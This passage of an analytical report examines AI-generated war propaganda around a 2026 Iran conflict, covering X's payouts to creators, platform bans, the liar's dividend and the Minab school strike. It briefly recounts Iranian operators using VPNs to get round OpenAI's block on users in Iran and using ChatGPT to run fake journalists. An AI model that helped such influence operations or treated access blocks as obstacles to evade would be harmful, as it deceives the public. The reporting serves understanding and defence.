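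Invented war scenes were common, including American soldiers in Iranian captivity, American jets falling from the sky and wrecked Israeli cities. One video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv drew more than 11 million views even though it was labeled as AI-generated, which suggests that a label doesn't always keep spectacular footage from drawing an audience.

The most popular post in each network was a news claim rather than a fake scene. In BRICS4CLICKS, a list of countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz drew more than 16 million views. In Verified4War, a rumour that Netanyahu was dead drew 16.5 million. People wanted news as much as they wanted explosions, and these accounts offered it sooner than outlets that check their facts. They could do so with the Netanyahu rumour because it was false.

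Views per like suggest the two audiences were not equally enthusiastic. The Iranian diplomats' posts got one like for about every 41 views in the same period, close to the rate for BRICS4CLICKS. Verified4War's posts had six times as many views per like. Readers may have clicked on the rumours to find out whether they were true, without approving of them. Fake engagement could also distort the numbers, and ISD thinks both networks probably inflated their popularity to some extent.

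A few accounts drew much of the networks' audience. "Times of Iran News", which had changed its name 69 times since 2021, drew about 40 percent of Verified4War's views. Users with more than 50,000 followers also helped spread BRICS4CLICKS posts, sharing or replying to them over 2,000 times, and Iran's embassies in South Africa and Australia were among the accounts that shared them.

ISD found no other evidence of state backing and could not tell whether the operators wanted money or believed in the cause. Verified4War looks slightly more like a business. It posted questions designed to attract replies, such as whether readers supported Iran becoming a nuclear state, and its main account used many names, which suggests that someone was following topics or dodging suspension. BRICS4CLICKS posted a lot of ideological material, including antisemitic posts that glorified the Holocaust. But hateful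 posts can also earn money, and a believer has as much reason as a profiteer to buy a check mark. Whether the accounts kept supporting Iran after public interest faded would be better evidence of their motives than the first month's posts.

In ISD's view, the networks aimed to "amuse and entertain" people, not to convince or deceive them. That description fits the snarky posts and recycled Lego clips, but it fits the unlabelled footage of captured soldiers much less well. A false report of a prime minister's death is deceptive even if it was meant to amuse.

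### What X pays for

X has paid creators since 2023. To join the programme, a user needs a Premium subscription, at least 500 followers who are also subscribers, about five million impressions in the past three months and a verified identity, according to ThePrint's *Deluge of AI-generated Iran war videos from Pakistan* (2026). In wartime, a single viral post can bring all five million impressions. X keeps its payment formula secret, but creators earn more when their posts get more engagement, according to *X tries to undo its monetization mess* in Indicator, a newsletter on digital deception. The only estimate of earnings, a rough one from *X to ban users from earning revenue* in the news digest Briefly, is hundreds of dollars a month for someone approaching 100,000 followers. That would be a useful wage in much of South Asia, though only a small side income in California.

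On 3 March 2026, three days after the war began, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that creators who post AI-made war videos without disclosing that they are AI-made would lose revenue sharing for 90 days, and permanently after another violation. X identifies these videos from Community Notes, or from metadata and other traces that AI tools leave in a file.

The rule covers only people in the payment programme, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). The offending post stays up. According to Tress, in *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*, Bier did not mention still images or any reduction in a fake's reach. He also did not mention older tricks, such as passing off video game footage as real. One game clip, captioned as an Iranian plane attacking an American ship, had more than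 seven million views, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Finally Tries to Stop the Epidemic* reports. The governor of Texas shared it, then deleted his post. For a decade, people reposted the same three clips from the game Arma 3 at the start of every new conflict, according to 404 Media (2026).

A day later, Bier described a case that shows what the rule was for. X had found a man in Pakistan running 31 accounts that posted AI war videos. All were hacked, and on 27 February someone had renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar. The American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February, so the man may have expected war, or the date may reflect a different time zone. Bier did not say who hacked the accounts, though NDTV's *X Exposes Pakistan Man Using 31 Accounts To Post AI Videos* assumes it was the same man.

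When someone asked whether anyone was paying for this propaganda, Bier replied that in 99 percent of cases people were trying to game X's payments. He called them "broke people" who cared about impressions, not politics. As evidence, he said X had removed "IDF Girl" accounts, which pose as Israeli soldiers and were also run from Pakistan. Accounts run from the same country but supporting opposite sides do suggest a commercial motive. But Bier published no data behind the 99 percent, and X has an interest in presenting the problem as one it can fix by withholding payments.

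The best evidence on enforcement is a count by Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *X and Trump admin decide fact-checking is good, actually*. Using notes published up to the evening before the announcement, they found that X was displaying notes on 11 posts with undisclosed or misleading AI images or videos of the war, which had 36 million views in total. Another 38 posts, with 47 million views in total, had notes that volunteers had proposed but too few raters had approved. If X relied on displayed notes alone, more than half of the views in this sample would have gone to posts that escaped the penalty. Posts with displayed notes did average more views, though, at 3.3 million against 1.2 million for the others. Every account with a displayed note had a blue check mark and so might have been eligible for payment.

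Notes are also slow. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the typical AI video waited 11.3 hours for anyone to propose a note, compared with 9.1 hours for a video with a false caption. Once someone proposed a note, raters agreed more readily on AI videos than on falsely captioned ones, perhaps because flaws in the picture show that it is AI-generated. Even when a note comes after the views, the threat of losing future payments could deter creators who expect to be caught.

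Two weeks later, fakes were still plentiful. AFP reported in *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (The News, 2026) that X did not answer when asked how many accounts it had cut off. One subscriber who had posted an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire ignored Bier's personal request to label it, and the video passed two million views. X has since taken down many of the BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War accounts, though ISD could not tell whether X knew they were connected.

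X also considered changing how it pays creators. In March, Bier planned to give more weight to impressions from a creator's own region, which would have cut the earnings of someone in Pakistan posting for Americans. Elon Musk, who owns X, paused the plan, according to Indicator. By early July, Bier was sharing internal data that, in Indicator's reading, showed the highest-paid creators were bad for the platform.

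### Whom the demand favours

Several things about wartime demand seem to help the weaker side, including the appeal of surprise. A story about Iran shooting down an F-35, among the most advanced fighters in the world, is more exciting than one about the United States destroying an Iranian jet, because people expect the American success. A BGR writer who had followed AI closely for over two years still stopped at one such image to wonder whether it might be true.

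Sympathy also affects what audiences reward. In experiments published in 2007, Joseph Vandello, Nadav Goldschmied and David Richards found that people tended to support whichever side they saw as disadvantaged, both in Olympic contests and in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Supporting a side in a questionnaire is different from sharing a video, but the finding fits Brandt's remark that the format favours underdogs. A rich state can't easily buy this advantage, because spending more makes it look stronger.

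A shortage of real footage could also explain the fakes that flattered Iran in June 2025. Tehran's residents had posted real pictures of the Israeli strikes, while Israel had discouraged pictures of the Iranian ones, which left more room to fake the Iranian strikes. Iran may also have had more sympathizers online than Israel because of where people live. EDMO's counts cannot separate these causes. If the shortage was the main one, the advantage belongs to whichever side attacks a country that restricts footage, whether that side is strong or weak.

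The stronger side also attracted attention. Having real explosions to film helps a country produce spectacle, and the White House's strike videos drew tens of millions of views. Both governments have moved towards mockery and bravado because those formats attract viewers. The Reuters Institute notes that even official accounts now openly share false content, whereas fakes earlier in the Israel-Hamas war relied more on recycled footage.

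Iran's clearest gain is work it doesn't pay for. The Philippine page, the TikTok fantasist and perhaps the man in Pakistan all made Iran look formidable without any known instruction from Tehran. Others act from conviction. A user who posted an AI video of Tel Aviv under bombardment defended it by writing that "the devastation it evokes is real" and mirrored what Palestinians had suffered, according to The JC's *X cracks down on users who post trivial and misleading AI content* (2026). After an Israeli strike on Rafah in May 2024, people shared "All Eyes on Rafah", an obviously artificial picture of a vast tent camp, more than 47 million times, a scale of voluntary sharing that no ministry could have paid for.

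However, such volunteers help any state with a popular cause, and they can leave. The profiteers are even less reliable, because the same trade produced both "Iran War Monitor" and "IDF Girl".

### What the crowd wanted and Iran did not

A state that relies on popular demand has to accept what is popular. The F-35 story delighted Iran's supporters for weeks, and state television broadcast a picture of the wreckage that Factnameh judged almost certainly AI-made. On 10 July 2025 state television withdrew the claim and blamed it on a "Zionist psychological operation". Officials had repeated the claim, so the retraction embarrassed the government in front of the people most inclined to believe it. Press TV also published a fake video of a missile hitting Tel Aviv and soon deleted it.

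The BRICS4CLICKS network was a liability for Iran in other ways. Its posts echoed the official Iranian line that Trump had started the war to distract attention from the files on the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. About 200 of its posts mentioned Epstein, and they drew 17.7 million views. But one of its accounts combined the Epstein theme with praise for Nazi Germany and a video of Hitler. That would repel many of the antiwar Americans whom Iran's diplomats were courting, and two Iranian embassies had been reposting the network's material.

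The fake scenes of Iranian victory may also have undercut Iran's best argument abroad, that it was the victim of an attack. Alimardani and Gregory cite a human rights group's estimate that at least 417 Iranian civilians had been killed by 25 June 2025. Viewers who had just seen an AI-generated video of Tel Aviv burning, made by an admirer of Iran, had less reason to sympathize with Iran.

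## Who controls the channels

During the war, Iran's supporters posted almost entirely on services that Iran does not own. American companies run YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and X, and American investors took control of TikTok's US business in January 2026. Cheap content can reach an audience only while such companies carry it. A government that broadcasts from its own transmitters depends much less on its enemy, which can jam the signal but cannot easily shut down the station.

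There are six main points at which someone can interrupt a weaker state's propaganda:

| Control point | Who can cut it | What the weaker state loses |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Companies such as OpenAI and Google | Help with writing, translation and animation |
| Social platforms | Google, Meta, X and TikTok | Its accounts and their followers |
| App stores | Apple and Google | New users for its apps |
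| Payments | The US Treasury, through banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Donations, advertising income and paid subscriptions |
| Satellite imagery | Companies that sell pictures taken from orbit | Independent proof of damage |
| Internet access | Mostly the weaker state's own government | Its citizens as viewers and volunteers |

### YouTube's ban on Explosive Media

YouTube closed Explosive Media's channel on 27 March 2026, less than three weeks after the group's first Lego-style video. A spokesman told AFP that the channel had broken the company's rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams, but he did not elaborate (The Star, *YouTube suspends pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump*, 2026). Those rules cover misleading thumbnails, comment spam, financial scams and the unauthorised use of other people's content (The National, 2026). The group imitated a toy brand and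 asked viewers for cryptocurrency, so more than one of the rules might apply.

The group gave a different reason, complaining in April that YouTube had taken the channel down "again" for "violent content" (Combs, 2026, *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube*). If YouTube removed a replacement channel as well as the original, that would explain why Small Wars Journal dates the removal to 12 April. The journal also suggests, without evidence, that American officials quietly encouraged the ban.

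Other companies decided differently. Instagram blocked the group's account for several hours on 9 April and then restored it, while its accounts on X, TikTok and Telegram kept running.

On 13 April Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, protested, asking why the country of Pixar and Disney had shut down an animation channel. He said it wanted to "suppress the truth about their 'illegal war' on Iran", according to the progressive American news site Common Dreams. Iran itself has blocked YouTube since 2009. Ravanshad reports in *Crackdown On Iran's Popular YouTube Platform Could Herald More Restrictions* that the authorities have also moved against Azad, a popular Persian-language YouTube platform, accusing it of publishing "falsehoods". Baghaei still had a point, because a company based in one of the warring countries had silenced the other side's satirists without saying exactly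 what they had done wrong.

The American government could not easily have ordered the ban. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. American sanctions law has also exempted films, publications and other "informational materials" since 1988. Companies face no such limits and can remove almost anything. Copyright owners have some leverage because American platforms risk lawsuits if they ignore valid complaints. Neither Lego nor Warner Bros, which made *The Lego Movie*, had replied to The National's questions by mid-April.

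### AI models and the fake journalists

American AI companies can refuse to serve Iranian propagandists, as OpenAI does. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation it called "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven journalists from the United States and other Western countries and pitched their articles to real publications. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The articles became more frequent after the 2026 war began.

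The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. A hundred articles in 15 months is about one a month for each invented journalist, and one or two people could have written them all in that time. AI probably helped most with the English. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

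The articles had a better chance of being read because the outlets already had readers. Most outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly two million Facebook followers, though only some of them would have seen any given article. Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* places the stories in American outlets. But OpenAI said the outlets were "around the world" and did not name them, so the American share is unknown.

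One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer. Instagram listed his account as based in Iran, and X showed that he connected through an Android app from West Asia. An editor who looked him up could probably have found this out in a minute.

OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind the operation. But the operators had used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get around the company's existing block on users in Iran. They can do so again or use another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that such groups may use several models at different stages of their work. OpenAI found the Chinese network Spamouflage using its tools in 2024, according to Michigan Public (2024), and the network was still running campaigns in 2026.

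A ban also does nothing about the people an operation has recruited. In a Russian case that OpenAI described alongside the Iranian one, operators used a false identity to run a research centre in Latin America. The centre's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and they wrote most of its material themselves.

### App stores and payments

Apple and Google decide which apps most phone owners can easily install. In 2017 Apple removed popular Iranian apps from its store, including the taxi service Snapp, citing American sanctions. The removals hurt Iranian businesses, but removing apps does less to limit propaganda aimed at foreigners, who watch it on apps they already have.

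The American government used the stores more forcefully against TikTok. Congress passed a law in 2024 that required the app's Chinese owner to sell the American business or leave, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Apple and Google then kept TikTok out of their American stores for almost four weeks. The group's Lego-style videos later drew more views on TikTok than on any other platform RRM Canada counted. Washington had recently shown that it could threaten this channel, though for reasons unrelated to Iran.

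Payments are harder to copy than videos, and American sanctions can affect them far outside the United States. The U.S. Treasury Department has widened the range of dealings with Iran that can bring penalties on foreigners to include digital assets and technology. On 2 June 2026 it sanctioned Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, which had handled more than half of the digital money flowing into the country in 2025, according to Willkie's *OFAC designates Iran’s largest digital asset exchanges* (2026). In April, Explosive Media had asked for donations in Bitcoin and Solana to cover its production costs. Supporters could still send the coins after the sanctions, but converting them into rials probably became harder.

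The sanctions did not shut the group down. Gooya News reported that its spokesman was still giving interviews at the end of November. A team of fewer than ten people who can make a video in a day needs little money, so it is hard to stop by cutting off its funds. Cheap tools therefore weaken this control point more than the others.

American companies have also been lax about doing business with Iranians under sanctions. Shortly before the war, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found more than two dozen X accounts of Iranian officials and state media with paid subscriptions. It also found advertisements, including one for Ritz-Carlton cruises, on YouTube channels linked to Babak Zanjani, a businessman whom the United States sanctioned in January 2026.

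### Satellite pictures

During the 2026 war, companies that sell satellite images limited their pictures of the Middle East. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at The Guardian, told the Reuters Institute that the limits significantly delayed her checks and were harming public-interest reporting. Since 1996, US law has also barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those foreign sellers offer.

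Iran's state-linked Tehran Times posted AI-generated pictures that it presented as satellite images of an American radar in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian drone. The post got almost a million views. With fewer real satellite images on sale, journalists take longer to expose such fakes, which helps Iran, but Iran also finds it harder to prove its real hits. Limits on the sale of images therefore hurt a truthful government more than a lying one. Iran could buy images from Chinese companies such as Chang Guang, which runs the Jilin-1 satellites, but sceptical foreigners might not trust a picture that Tehran chose to release.

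### Iran's own blackout

The Iranian government cut off more Iranians than any foreign company did. After the strikes began on 28 February, it imposed a blackout that affected 99 percent of the country. By 16 April the shutdown had lasted 1,128 hours, and NetBlocks, an organization that monitors internet access, called it the longest on record. Iran said it needed the blackout to stop misinformation. According to NetBlocks, the authorities gave selected users access so that they could spread the government's account abroad.

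The blackout both helped and hurt Iran's foreign propaganda. It cut off most of the Iranians who might have contradicted the government, but also the ordinary people whose phone footage had documented the Israeli strikes on Tehran in June 2025. Real pictures of bombed homes might have won Iran more sympathy than additional cartoons.

The blackout let a weak state shut out a strong one within its own borders. American officials could post as much Persian-language video as they liked, but most Iranians could not load it. Some get around the blackout with smuggled terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, which Iran outlawed in 2025. Everyone else sees only what the government permits. Iran has this control because the state runs the country's connections to the outside world and is willing to accept the consequences of closing them, not because it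 is wealthy.

### How the Lego-style videos got past the gatekeepers

404 Media points out that America's enemies in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam aimed leaflets, cartoons and radio broadcasts at American troops, but little of that material reached the United States. Iran's videos went straight to Americans' phones, mostly through accounts that weren't Iranian.

The Russian broadcaster RT and an Iranian state radio account promoted the first Lego-style video on X within 12 hours of its release. RRM Canada found that state media played a minimal role after that. It attributes only 4.38 percent of the 83 million views in March, or about 3.6 million, to accounts whose internet addresses were in Iran or Russia.

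RRM Canada does not make clear whether these accounts posted the videos or watched them. It uses the figure to argue that state media distributed few of the videos, which makes sense only if the figure refers to accounts that posted. If it refers to viewers, the blackout explains much of the small Iranian share. VPNs could also make some Iranian accounts appear to be elsewhere. Still, if the state apparatus had accounted for most of the views, it would have had to hide its location very thoroughly.

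News organizations helped distribute the videos. GB News, a British television channel, put one on TikTok under a caption that called it propaganda, and many people watched it there. According to Small Wars Journal, nearly all the major international media covered the videos, often as a novelty. They rarely showed a whole video but usually included its main themes. A broadcaster like Voice of America signs up thousands of local stations to carry its programmes, whereas Explosive Media got this exposure without asking, but it had no say in what the newsrooms cut or how they introduced the clips.

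Other users kept posting the videos on YouTube after the ban, and AFP judged that the ban had done little to limit the group's reach. AFP's judgment is an impression, since nobody has published view counts from before and after the ban. RRM Canada's total for March can't show whether AFP is right, because YouTube closed the channel with only four days of the month left.

Copycats are even harder to stop. RRM Canada found a growing number of people making similar videos, and a ban on a group in Tehran would not stop the nurse in Milwaukee who makes his own. Iran's embassies copied other people's work just as freely. When the embassy in South Africa posted German comedian Snicklink's AI song about the blockade, he replied with a new clip in which Trump complains that "you people are not supposed to publish my video", according to EBU Spotlight.

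### Channels the United States gave up

The United States owned satellite television and shortwave radio channels that no foreign company could close. These still work when a government turns off the internet, though Iran jams some of the signals. But by the time of the blackout, the administration had sent home much of the staff who made the programmes. It had also closed the State Department office that countered foreign information manipulation, in April 2025. According to Small Wars Journal, the American embassies in Bahrain, Indonesia and Azerbaijan sent cables urging Washington to do more against Iran's messaging.

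Brandt argues that Washington's usual tools would not have stopped the jokes in any case, because an embassy that mocks Trump under its own name is neither covert nor deceptive. Sanctions, exposure and cyber operations work against covert networks, while labels and deepfake detection work against deception.

She would use those tools where they fit. She recalls that US Cyber Command reportedly knocked Russia's Internet Research Agency offline for a few days around the 2018 midterm elections, which bought time without solving the problem. She also wants AI companies to publish more of what they see, because they can watch propagandists draft promotional material and performance reviews. OpenAI's account of the fake journalists, who left internal reports behind, is one example. She advises against covert American campaigns because she thinks Washington runs them badly and they damage its reputation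 when exposed.

Her larger proposal is to rebuild America's overseas public broadcasters, let them criticize the United States, and publicize the Iranian government's repression. This is the only part of her plan that would give Washington lasting channels of its own, but it would also be the slowest, since hiring Persian-speaking journalists takes months and winning back an audience may take years. The expense would be minor compared with the cost of the war.

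### Access at a rival's discretion

In March 2026 Iran reached tens of millions of foreigners through American companies while it was fighting the United States. This access was arguably fairly secure, because the Americans who could have ended it had reasons to hesitate. American law protected people who shared the videos, X was selling subscriptions to Iranian officials, and every removal gave Tehran a grievance. Brandt adds that Washington did not want to look frightened of "a bunch of plastic toys".

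The companies did not act together in this war, but they have in the past. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned RT and Sputnik, and YouTube blocked Russian state-funded channels worldwide. Strangers can re-upload a two-minute cartoon, but they cannot keep a foreign broadcaster running, because a ban takes away the subscribers, archive and source of income that it built up slowly. A weak state that relies on a rival's platforms can therefore win bursts of attention, but it will struggle to build a loyal weekly audience like that of the BBC World Service.

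This kind of access narrowed the gap in power while it lasted but did not close it, and American companies could have reversed much of the gain with little loss to themselves. Iran could deny the United States only one audience, the people inside Iran. That audience may matter more than 83 million views abroad to a government that fears its own citizens, but Iran would have controlled it just as tightly without generative media.

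## Credibility and the denial of real evidence

Iran's jokes worked on American platforms whether or not viewers trusted the Iranian government. But Iran also wanted foreigners to accept that American missiles had killed more than a hundred children at a school in the southern city of Minab, which they would do only if they trusted someone's evidence.

### Why credibility stays expensive

A source's credibility depends partly on its record, and no AI model can generate decades of past reporting. Independent witnesses are just as hard to produce. A government can set up a thousand accounts that agree with it, but they help only until readers find out who runs them. People also consider what a source would lose by lying. A newspaper that prints a fabricated photograph may lose subscribers, and its editor may lose a job. The account that called itself "Times of Iran News" had changed its name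 69 times and could change it again. Generative tools make lies cheaper to produce, but they don't give the liar more to lose, so they don't make a source's claims more convincing.

In *Our Infant Information Revolution*, Nye (2018) argued that the scarcity of attention, which he and Keohane had described in 1998, makes reputation more valuable, so governments fight harder to build their own and damage their rivals'. He thought material that looks like propaganda can backfire by costing a country its credibility. His example was the Iraq War, when pictures of Muslims living well in America could not repair the damage done by the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. The United States had ample money and production quality at the time. Nye left open whether credibility could ever be automated.

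His essay, a short opinion piece, argues that scarce attention makes credibility more valuable. That is true only if people use credibility to decide what to watch, and many of those who watched fake explosions in 2025 and 2026 evidently did not. Credibility matters more when people have to decide what happened than when they choose what to watch.

### Overt and hidden synthetic media

Overt synthetic media is plainly artificial, like a cartoon, while hidden synthetic media is meant to pass for a real recording. On 10 March 2026 a Lego-style video showed Trump, with Netanyahu beside him, launching the strike on the Minab school. Like the embassies' jokes, it did not depend on anyone taking it for real. A fabricated photograph of the victims puts its source's credibility at greater risk, because once someone exposes it, viewers have a reason to doubt the source's later pictures, including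 real ones.

The distinction is less clear in practice. The Lego video made the factual claim that the United States had hit the school, and some viewers may have accepted it without evidence. Alexios Mantzarlis, who edits Indicator, told the Reuters Institute that AI content sticks in the back of people's minds as they scroll, whether or not it is realistic. He wants platforms to remove or label deceptive fakes, but for obvious ones he only wants them to stop pushing the content into everyone's feed.

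Accounts can also be hidden media. Recorded Future describes a Hebrew-language account, Attack Alarm, that posed as an Israeli missile-warning service during the June 2025 war. After the strikes of February 2026, the account dropped the pretence and posted openly pro-Iranian material, some of it AI-generated. This gave Israelis who had relied on its warnings good reason to stop reading it.

### The school in Minab

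The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on 28 February, the first day of the war, was the deadliest reported strike of the conflict, according to the Associated Press report *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). Iranian authorities put the dead at around 170. The Straits Times' *Six months on, grief still raw for Iran school parents* (2026) gives at least 155, mostly children, and reports that people were still searching for the bodies of three missing children in August. Forensic Architecture, a London research group that reconstructs attacks from images, and the broadcaster Sky News counted at least 121 children and 26 teachers, according to Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”* (2026). The Iranian total is about 15 percent above that minimum, and parents or rescuers could account for the difference, so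 the Iranian government's figure was close to the truth despite its long record of lying.

Many people did not believe a photograph that Iran's foreign minister posted of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some accounts run by Iranians abroad who oppose the government called it AI-generated. Investigators later confirmed that it was authentic, as Mahsa Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot (2026) recount in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that the doubters relied on impressions, for example that the lighting was too good or that the mourners seemed to be performing.

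Others denied the evidence without mentioning AI. The German broadcaster DW checked a claim that footage of crowds at the ruined school actually showed the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. The footage was authentic and came from Minab. People were attributing real pictures to the wrong events long before generative AI existed, so AI does not explain all of the denials.

Fake images did circulate beside the real ones. On 3 March an X post about "165 coffins of schoolgirls" carried a picture of bodies wrapped in white cloth. The American fact-checking site Lead Stories, in *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral* (2026), found signs of AI in the picture, and its creator later admitted using AI. The British charity Full Fact found that a fake burial image, possibly the same one, did not match the pictures of graves released by Iranian state media. The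 earliest poster Full Fact could find said the image was symbolic.

Whoever made that image was probably grieving for the girls, not working for Tehran, but it still gave doubters a fake to cite. A reader who heard that "the Minab burial picture" was AI could easily think this meant the photograph of the real graves. Something like this seems to have happened in India, where a spokesperson for the opposition Congress party shared a real aerial photograph of the burial, and the Indian fact-checkers at Alt News had to correct fact-checks that had wrongly called it fake.

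US President Donald Trump also cast doubt on the evidence. Reuters reported on 6 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces probably responsible. The next day Trump told reporters, without citing evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran" (CBS News, *Trump says he believes bombing of Iranian girls' school*, 2026). By 24 June he was saying that it might never be known who was at fault (Pamuk and Singh, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*, 2026). In July, when a Fox News interviewer asked him about releasing the military's investigation, he suggested that photographs of American munitions at the site "are AI" (Zhang, *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*, 2026).

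The evidence against him was strong. Samaneh Moafi of Forensic Architecture told Democracy Now! that video of a second wave of strikes shows the outline of a Tomahawk cruise missile, a weapon that only the United States had among the warring countries. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review that counted at least 123 dead children and blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI in choosing targets. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarizes the findings.

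### The liar's dividend

The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a wrongdoer gains when real evidence can be dismissed as fake. The wrongdoer only needs the audience to know that pictures are easy to fake, and does not have to forge anything or prove that a particular picture is forged.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose that when an atrocity has happened, a convincing picture of it has a 90 percent chance of appearing online. When it has not happened, the chance that someone would fake such a picture used to be 5 percent, because faking took skill, but cheap tools raise it to 60 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the following results for audiences with different initial trust in the people making the claim.

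| Belief before the picture | After it, when fakes are rare | After it, when fakes are common |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 27% |
| 50% | 95% | 60% |
| 80% | 99% | 86% |

Cheap fakes lowered belief in the distrusted claimant by 55 percentage points and in the trusted one by 13. A good photograph could nearly make up for a bad reputation when fakes were rare, but once they are common, the audience mostly relies on what it already believed.

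People do not usually reason so carefully, and many of those who dismissed the graves disliked the Iranian government too much to want to believe it. The best experimental test, by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, involved more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. This should be somewhat reassuring about Minab, where there was plenty of video, though the experiments took place before convincing AI video was cheap, and false denials of video may work better now.

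### Who loses most

The stronger side has less need of bystanders' photographs, because it has satellites, cameras on its aircraft and reporters who travel with its forces. A weaker population often has only its phones. Alimardani and Rigot write that after Minab the burden fell on the victims to prove that their deaths and grief were real.

A smaller example comes from Gaza. Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old displaced from the north, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation. Their evidence was the garbled English embroidered on his blanket. Mass-produced textiles often carry misspelled English as decoration, but garbled text is also a well-known flaw of AI images. He spent hours arguing that he was real, and people who believed his accusers had a reason not to donate.

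Doubt can also put people in physical danger. During the June 2025 war, according to Alimardani and Rigot, many Iranians assumed that their government was inventing or exaggerating civilian deaths, and did not think the strikes were dangerous until they saw the results. They also distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings, some of which described the areas vaguely or wrongly. AI-generated emergency alerts and forged official messages circulated at the same time. A Tehran resident who received a warning at night, with the internet down, had no good way to tell whether it was genuine.

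Anyone with something to deny can benefit from the liar's dividend, not just the stronger state, and a weak state can use it against its own people. Iran's government, which is much stronger than the protesters it shoots at, has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. The main losers are civilians, who cannot easily establish a reputation separate from their government's.

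Real evidence can prevail eventually, but denial delays it. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that AI fakes have not changed how his investigators examine possible war crimes, but have slowed them down. People who preserve evidence for courts now also have to show that an image is not synthetic. Trump made his remark about AI more than four months after the strike, when the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Such a delay may be enough for a government that wants to get through a war without admitting something.

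Iran's best evidence about Minab came from foreign journalists, many of them from the countries that had attacked it or their allies. Reuters, NBC News, Bloomberg and Sky News established American responsibility far more convincingly than Iranian officials could have. In September, Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV, also relied on American sources. Its report *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who said that US officials knew within hours that their military was responsible. Readers had more reason to believe these officials than to believe PressTV. Keohane and Nye expected credibility to favour open societies, and here it did, although the result was unwelcome to the US government. Iran got this help because its accusation was true, and AI tools would not have persuaded Reuters of a false one.

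### Fabrications that hurt their own side

Iran's supporters and state media made it easier to disbelieve the truth about Minab. The Tehran Times had posted fake satellite pictures of a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Manisha Ganguly of The Guardian told the Reuters Institute that such images let people aligned with a state "cosmetically validate official accounts". Most viewers treat satellite pictures as impartial measurements. A state newspaper that publishes fake ones weakens a kind of evidence its country may later need, such as to show where American missiles fell.

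On 1 March, the day after the strike on the school, Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. According to Recorded Future, an AI-generated video of the ship in flames, with fighter jets dropping into the sea, circulated at the same time and drew a public rebuke from Trump. Nobody has shown that the Iranian state made the video. A lie about sinking a carrier would be hard to sustain, since the ship has a crew of about 5,000 and the navy could not have hidden its loss for long.

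When Trump suggested in July that the Minab photographs were AI-generated, he could therefore draw on real examples of pro-Iranian fakery that his audience had probably heard of, which made his claim more plausible. These fakes may not have caused his denial, since he had blamed Iran in March without mentioning AI and might have found another excuse.

The clearest case of a state losing credibility through fake media is Iran's coverage of pro-government crowds. During the January 2026 protests, Iranian state media aired a video of government supporters lining an enormous flag, taken from a post that TikTok had labelled as AI. When large pro-government gatherings took place during the war, people dismissed New York Times photographs of them as AI too. Some would have done so anyway, because they could not believe that the government had so many supporters.

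No one has measured how much trust Iran lost abroad by spreading fakes. It may not have been much, because Iranian state media had little to lose among Western audiences. A state with a poor reputation therefore has a kind of advantage, since it loses less trust than a trusted rival when it is caught. Israel's foreign minister posted a probably AI-made clip of the Evin prison strike, and the BBC and Sky News, which shared it, had more credibility to lose than the Tehran Times ever had. Iran's fakes did the most harm to ordinary Iranians who had real pictures to show.

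### False verdicts from chatbots and detectors

Many people now use software to check whether a picture is real. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reported that five days into the war, users were already flagging real images as false and sharing false ones as real. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated images and videos, so people had good reason to check.

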